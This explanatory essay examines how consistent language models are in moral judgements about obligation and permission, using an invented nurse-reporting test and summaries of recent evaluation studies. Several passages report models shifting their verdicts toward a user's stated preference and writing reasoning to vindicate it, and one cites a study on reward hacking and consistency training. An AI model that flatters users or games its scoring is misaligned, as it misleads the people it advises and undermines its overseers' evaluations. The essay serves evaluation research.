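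The rise in acceptance of the user's framing is small, and the measured rate depends heavily on the judge. When a larger Gemma model scored the same replies, the untrained model's acceptance rate was 54.3% rather than 5.2%, but the rate still rose after training, by 4.3 percentage points. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model that learns to reach a verdict will take its premises from the nearest source, the user's prompt. This guess is reasonable and fits the results with worked examples, which made the model both more decisive and more accepting of the user's framing.

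The trained model became less consistent at judging pairs of arguments written by people. Its preference flipped with the order of the arguments in 38.5% of cases, up from 29.9%. The tournament had rewarded the model for how it wrote arguments, not for how it judged them, and the improvement in writing didn't carry over to judging. A model can therefore become more consistent in the role a developer tests while becoming less consistent in another.

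### More "must", but more duties?

Training also increased the model's use of "must" and "should", by about one standard deviation between its first and second pass through the dilemmas. The reward favoured these words more than any other feature that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tracked. Longer answers accompanied much of the rise, which falls to about a quarter of a standard deviation after they adjust for length.

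More frequent use of words like "must" in free text doesn't show that the trained model recognises more duties. In one published example, the model writes that "we must move beyond sentimentality" to resolve the dilemma, but this "must" is advice about how to argue and doesn't make any act obligatory. "Can", "may" and "might" also became more frequent overall, though not when the model argued as a Kantian, so the change isn't a simple move from permission to duty. Asking the model directly whether an act is obligatory or permitted would show whether its verdicts had changed along with its style.

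### Rewarding consistency itself

If ordinary preference tuning ignores conflicts between answers, developers could reward the model for avoiding them. For example, they could ask all four questions about an act in separate conversations and give a reward only if the answers match a row of the table of statuses. Unlike the reward in ordinary preference tuning, this one would depend on the answers to several prompts at once.

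A model can most easily earn that reward by treating every act, including murder, as optional. The developer would therefore have to add cases with settled verdicts, such as gratuitous cruelty, life-saving help that requires no sacrifice, and the choice between two equally good charities, so that a model could not earn full marks by giving the same verdict every time.

Some evidence suggests that rewarding a model for agreeing with itself can make its faults worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested five methods of consistency training on models with known faults, though not on moral questions. The training increased sycophancy by 19.8% in the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B, but reduced it by only 0.2% in the instruction-tuned version. Reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, fell by about 15% in both. So the effect depends on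 the fault and on the model's earlier training, and instruction tuning seems to have protected the model from the increase in sycophancy.

That is a further reason to doubt that tuning and consistency are simply opposed. It also suggests removing a model's bias toward a particular word or the user's view before training it for moral consistency, because training it to answer consistently may otherwise make that bias more reliable.

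The developer would also need to test the model on questions it wasn't trained on. A model could learn that "must she report?" and "may she stay silent?" take opposite answers without learning anything about duties. Improvement on constraints left out of training would be better evidence. For example, a model trained only on duality might also become less likely to affirm two duties separately but deny the duty to do both, in cases where the agent can do both. A memorised rule about pairs of questions would not explain that improvement well.

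## What an inconsistency shows about a model

In an invented test, a model answers yes to "Must the nurse report her colleague?" in 85% of 200 conversations, and yes to "May the nurse stay silent?" in 70% of another 200. Duality requires the two rates to add up to 100%, but they add up to 155%, a difference too large to be chance with this many conversations. The model's answers about the nurse are inconsistent, but we can't infer from that alone what its judgement is, or whether it has one.

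### Five explanations for one contradiction

The model may have no settled judgement about the nurse, or it may have one that the yes-or-no format distorts. It may misread "must" or "may", or interpret the two prompts as questions about different things. It may also reject the duality of obligation and permission. Each explanation predicts a different result if the tester asks a further question.

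| Explanation | Further test | What would support it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No settled judgement | Make the theft more serious, then less | The yes rates barely move, or move erratically | Both rates move a long way, in the right directions |
| Distorting format | Ask for "obligatory", "optional" or "forbidden" | The excess over 1 nearly disappears | The excess falls from 0.55 to 0.02 |
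| Misread word | Ask the same questions about castling in chess | The model gets the chess answers wrong | The model is right 99% of the time |
| Different questions | State the same standard and facts in both prompts | The excess nearly disappears | The excess falls from 0.55 to 0.50 |
| Rejected principle | Ask whether someone can have a duty to do something and be free not to do it | The model answers yes | The model answers yes 2% of the time |

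The usual way to look for a settled judgement is to repeat the prompt. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) did this with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, asking them to predict the emoji for a tweet. Even at a setting that allows little randomness, more than half of the items got inconsistent answers across five runs, whereas answers to mathematical problems were stable. This is weaker evidence against settled judgement than it sounds, because a model that gives its most common answer 85% of the time will give inconsistent answers across five runs on 56% of items. Guessing an emoji also has little to do with values.

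Repeating the questions is also inconclusive for the invented model. Its answers to the same question do vary, differing in about 34% of pairs on average. But a "must" answer contradicts a "may" answer in 64% of pairs, and variation between coherent verdicts could not produce rates that sum to 1.55.

Changing the facts is more informative. Suppose the yes rates for "must she report?" and "may she stay silent?" become 97% and 29% when the theft leaves a patient without pain relief, and 16% and 99% when the colleague took one paracetamol for a headache. Something in the model responds to how serious the theft is, and it shifts both answers the way a judgement about reporting should.

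The format test shows what that judgement is. When asked for the moral status of reporting, the model answers "obligatory" 60% of the time, "optional" 38% and "forbidden" 2%. When asked in separate conversations for the status of silence, it answers "forbidden" 58% of the time. These answers are almost coherent. They imply yes rates of about 60% and 40% for the original questions, so the yes-or-no format added 25 to 30 points to each. A single bias toward "yes" of about 1.3 in log-odds would explain both increases. It would also explain why the excess shrinks when the theft is very serious or trivial, because the same shift in log-odds changes a probability less when it is already near 0 or 1.

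The status question could have its own bias, for example toward the middle option, so the tester should vary the order of the three answers. Format effects of this size are plausible. The research group RIET Lab tested whether twelve frontier models could apply a moral principle to a case, and its follow-up experiments suggested that output format and task framing caused a large share of the low scores.

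The other three explanations fit the evidence less well. The chess answers show that the model understands "must" and "may", at least outside ethics. Telling it to judge by moral standards and set aside the law and hospital policy removes only 0.05 of the excess. The model also accepts duality when asked about it directly, as even people who believe in moral dilemmas can. Rejecting the principle would be a more plausible explanation if the model had violated "ought implies can" or agglomeration instead.

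The invented model leans toward judging that there is a duty to report, but it isn't sure, and it also answers yes too readily. Two of the five explanations are partly right, and a tester looking for a single cause would have missed one of them.

### Do unstable answers mean that a model has no moral views?

Some people would draw a much bigger conclusion from the original 1.55:

1. To have a moral view is to have stable dispositions to judge and act in line with it.
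2. A language model's answers to moral questions are not stable.
3. Therefore, a language model has no moral views.

Most philosophers who write about belief accept something like the first premise, but few accept a version strict enough for this argument. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes dispositionalism, the view that believing something means having a suitable set of dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. Some versions include dispositions to have conscious experiences. Someone who holds such a version may deny that models have views on the grounds that they lack consciousness, even if their answers are perfectly consistent.

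On a rival account, interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. The predictions can sometimes fail. A stricter criterion, from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, requires a model to assert a claim consistently when asked about it directly. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a similar criterion but warns that question-answering gives only a limited view of a model's beliefs.

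Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four requirements for a state inside a model to count as belief-like. It should be accurate on questions where we expect the model to know the answer, coherent, the same across different subjects, and used by the model in producing its output. Coherence includes giving the same answer to a reworded sentence. But Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four requirements as matters of degree, and point out that people aren't perfectly coherent either.

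Wording also strongly affects people's answers to moral questions. Kurthy and colleagues found this when they asked about a man called Walter who had promised someone an airport lift, but nobody concluded that people have no views about promises.

The comparison with people is limited because current chatbots without memory start each conversation in the same state. They can correct a contradiction in one conversation and repeat it in the next, whereas a person who notices that she has contradicted herself will usually give up one of the claims and may remember doing so. If having a view requires being able to revise it permanently, these chatbots may not have views, whatever their violation rates.

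The second premise treats contradiction and instability as the same fault, but an agent can contradict itself in a stable way. Suppose we could score how strongly a model favours reporting in each of many cases, from 0 to 1. The model answers yes to "must she report?" whenever the score is above 0.5, and yes to "may she stay silent?" whenever the score is below 0.8. It will then contradict itself in every case that scores between 0.5 and 0.8. Yet we could predict all of its answers from the score alone, as we would expect if it had a stable view and two badly matched ways of expressing it.

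Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models behave like this on factual questions, such as whether a patient has kidney disease or a player in a party game is secretly the werewolf. In each of three subject areas, they gave nine models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. They estimated one hidden number per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

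For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The predictions were less accurate for weaker models. The confidence at which those models acted also changed with the framing, and was often higher for accepting a bet than for making an equivalent decision worded differently. Smolin and Wilder suggest that it is useful to treat even these models as having degrees of belief, which they express on inconsistent scales. They add that the reluctance to bet might be ordinary risk aversion, in which case the two framings weren't quite equivalent.

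Nobody seems to have repeated this with duties. A number inside the model that predicts its moral answers also might not represent the model's own view. It might instead track what most people would think of the act. Herrmann and Levinstein stress that many such properties are as coherent as belief.

Evidence from moral questions is less favourable to the models. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user described a dilemma and gave one reason for an action and one against. The four models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, ignored irrelevant remarks about the weather. But swapping the order of the two reasons reversed their recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, mostly in favour of the reason given last.

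Tennant and colleagues compare this to a model that answers 4 to "3 + 1" and 5 to "1 + 3", which must be reasoning badly whatever working it shows. The comparison is a good argument that something has gone wrong, but it doesn't show that the model lacks moral beliefs, because a pupil who made the same mistake would still have beliefs about addition. Some of the reversals may also have an innocent explanation. The order effect was significant only when the reasons came in separate messages, and a user who raises an objection after hearing the first advice may be showing which way she leans. The study also ran each conversation only once because of cost, so some of the reversals could be random variation, though random variation wouldn't consistently favour the last reason.

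In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested models' preferences between outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from worst to best. Each comparison set all seven versions of a statement against a fixed alternative, and a model passed if its rate of choosing the statement never fell as the statement improved. GPT-5.4 passed 41% of comparisons without reasoning and 59% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54% and 74%.

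Those scores are far from perfect but well above chance, since seven different rates in random order would pass only once in 5,040 attempts. The test is strict, since one small dip counts as a failure. But a model that always picked the first option would also pass. Ajayi and colleagues showed the options equally often in each order, so such a model would choose every version half the time, with no dips. They therefore also measured whether the choice rates showed an upward trend.

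A model might reach one view in one conversation and a different view in another, so a view may belong to a conversation rather than to the model as a whole. Smolin and Wilder let two models reason about a case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. To find out whether this happens with the nurse, a tester could save one piece of the model's reasoning about her and put "must she report?" and "may she stay silent?" to separate copies of that conversation. If the contradiction disappears, the model has a coherent view within each conversation but not across conversations.

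Even if both premises were true of the nurse's case, they would show only that the model has no view about the nurse. The same model might condemn gratuitous cruelty in every conversation, however the question was worded. The evidence supports the claim that particular models lack particular views, but not that language models have no moral views at all.

### A consistent model with a bad rule

Suppose another model follows the rule that nobody may ever report a colleague. Its answers about the nurse match the "forbidden" row of the table of statuses, so it passes every test of duality. It also passes the test of "ought implies can", because the nurse can always stay silent, and the test of agglomeration, because she can stay silent about two colleagues as easily as about one. Rewording the case doesn't change the model's answers, because they depend only on whether the act is a report about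 a colleague.

The model's violation rate is zero on all four constraints. When the scenario is changed so that the colleague is a surgeon who has arrived drunk and is about to operate, the model's answer is still that the nurse should keep quiet.

Consistency has some value even here. Ajayi and colleagues argue that we can trust an agent only if its values are both reasonable and coherent, since we can't predict what an incoherent agent will do in a new situation. The silent-colleague model is at least predictable, so a hospital could learn its rule and refuse to use the model, though it couldn't tell from a consistency score that it should refuse.

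Matching human answers isn't enough to show good moral judgement either. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compares this to mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers, including their mistakes, would not be good at the subject. Training can also make a model more consistent without making its answers better. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' model flipped its answers less often after training but got worse at picking the moral of a fable.

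### Judging reasons as well as verdicts

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated models' moral competence. Of these, 75% compared models' verdicts with a reference answer, 41% tested consistency, 39% assessed the quality of the reasoning, and 15% assessed whether the verdicts were reasonable.

Snoswell and colleagues object to reference answers because reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions. They propose asking of models what we ask of one another in a pluralistic society, and describe a reasonable agent as one that:

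- reaches verdicts within an acceptable range
- can justify them with adequate reasons
- is consistent across morally similar situations
- makes reasonable mistakes when it makes them.

Consistency is only one of the four. The silent-colleague model has it, but its verdict on the drunk surgeon is outside any acceptable range.

This proposal gives up an advantage of consistency testing, which is that a tester can check duality without holding any view about nursing ethics. Under the proposal, somebody has to decide which verdicts are acceptable, and that decision can be as contentious as the reference answers it replaces. The problem is manageable in extreme cases, since a tester can mark down a model that would let a drunk surgeon operate without settling whether the nurse must report the theft of one paracetamol tablet.

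Julia Haas and colleagues published a roadmap for testing moral competence in *Nature* in 2026. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service that interviewed co-author Joshua May, the roadmap distinguishes moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that matter. May notes that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning even to that of the *New York Times* ethics column, but he thinks plausible-sounding advice is not enough to show expertise.

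The roadmap recommends changing both morally relevant and morally irrelevant details. Deceiving a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine as part of a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Paraphrase tests cover only the irrelevant changes. The silent-colleague model would pass them but fail when the tester replaced the stolen-painkillers case with the drunk-surgeon case.

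Testers need to choose carefully which facts to change. Tennant and colleagues gave their models new facts that were meant to reverse the advice. In one case, a guest who had been advised to expose a resort's unethical practices replied that she had no WiFi and was leaving in two hours. A model that kept the same advice might be rigid, or it might have accounted for the fact that she could write about the resort from home.

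Most evaluations also make the relevant facts too easy to find. Snoswell and colleagues complain that almost every paper they surveyed used scenarios in which the experimenter had already picked out what mattered. When Kilov and colleagues mixed the important features with irrelevant details, several models did worse than non-expert humans, although models had outperformed non-experts on standard scenarios.

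A good justification doesn't prove competence, because a model might have defended the opposite verdict just as well. Tennant and colleagues found that when the user announced a preference, three of the four models moved their judgements toward it. The average shift was only 2% to 6.5% of the scale, but the models also wrote more reasoning that seemed designed to vindicate the user. To detect this, the tester has to compare the answer with one given to a user who announced the opposite preference.

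None of the papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey checked whether the reasons a model gave were the basis of its verdict. A tester can check this by changing the case so that the reason no longer applies. If the model answers that the nurse must report because patients are at risk, the tester can rewrite the case so that the colleague took expired tablets, was off duty and has since left nursing. If the model still answers that she must report, but gives a different reason, it was probably not relying on the risk to patients. One such result is inconclusive, because an act can be wrong for two reasons, but a model that gives a new reason every time is rationalising.

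### Seeking advice and reporting values

A nurse who asks a chatbot for advice sees one answer and doesn't know what it would have told her if she had worded the question differently. That answer may affect her more than she realises. Nokhiz and colleagues cite an experiment in which ChatGPT's inconsistent advice about trolley-style dilemmas shifted people's judgements, and people underestimated its influence.

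She can run a small version of the duality test herself. If the chatbot says she must report, she can open a new conversation, describe the same facts and ask whether she may stay silent. It helps to leave out what she is inclined to do, because the models in Tennant and colleagues' study shifted toward the user's stated view, in single cases by up to 75% of the scale. If the chatbot says both that she must report and that she may stay silent, its verdict gives her little reason to do either. She may still learn from the considerations it raised, such as danger to patients, because she can judge those for herself. If the answers agree, she has ruled out one fault, but she should still ask what the verdict is based on.

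An evaluator who publishes a model's values has less excuse for relying on one wording. Someone who asked the invented model only the "must" question would report that it strongly favours a duty to speak up, while someone who asked only the "may" question would report that it readily permits silence. Both would have recorded its answers correctly, but the status question shows that the model is closer to undecided than either report suggests.

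One prompt can be enough if somebody has checked it against other prompts. For the best models in Smolin and Wilder's study, a single request for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. That result is about factual questions, so anyone evaluating moral views would have to repeat the check with questions about duties and permissions.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, attributes a belief to a model only when the model's answers to several related questions agree. A survey of moral values could do the same, but it should then report the share of cases it excluded. Otherwise, a model that is consistent about murder but contradicts itself about most workplace dilemmas will appear to have firm moral views, because the results will omit those dilemmas.
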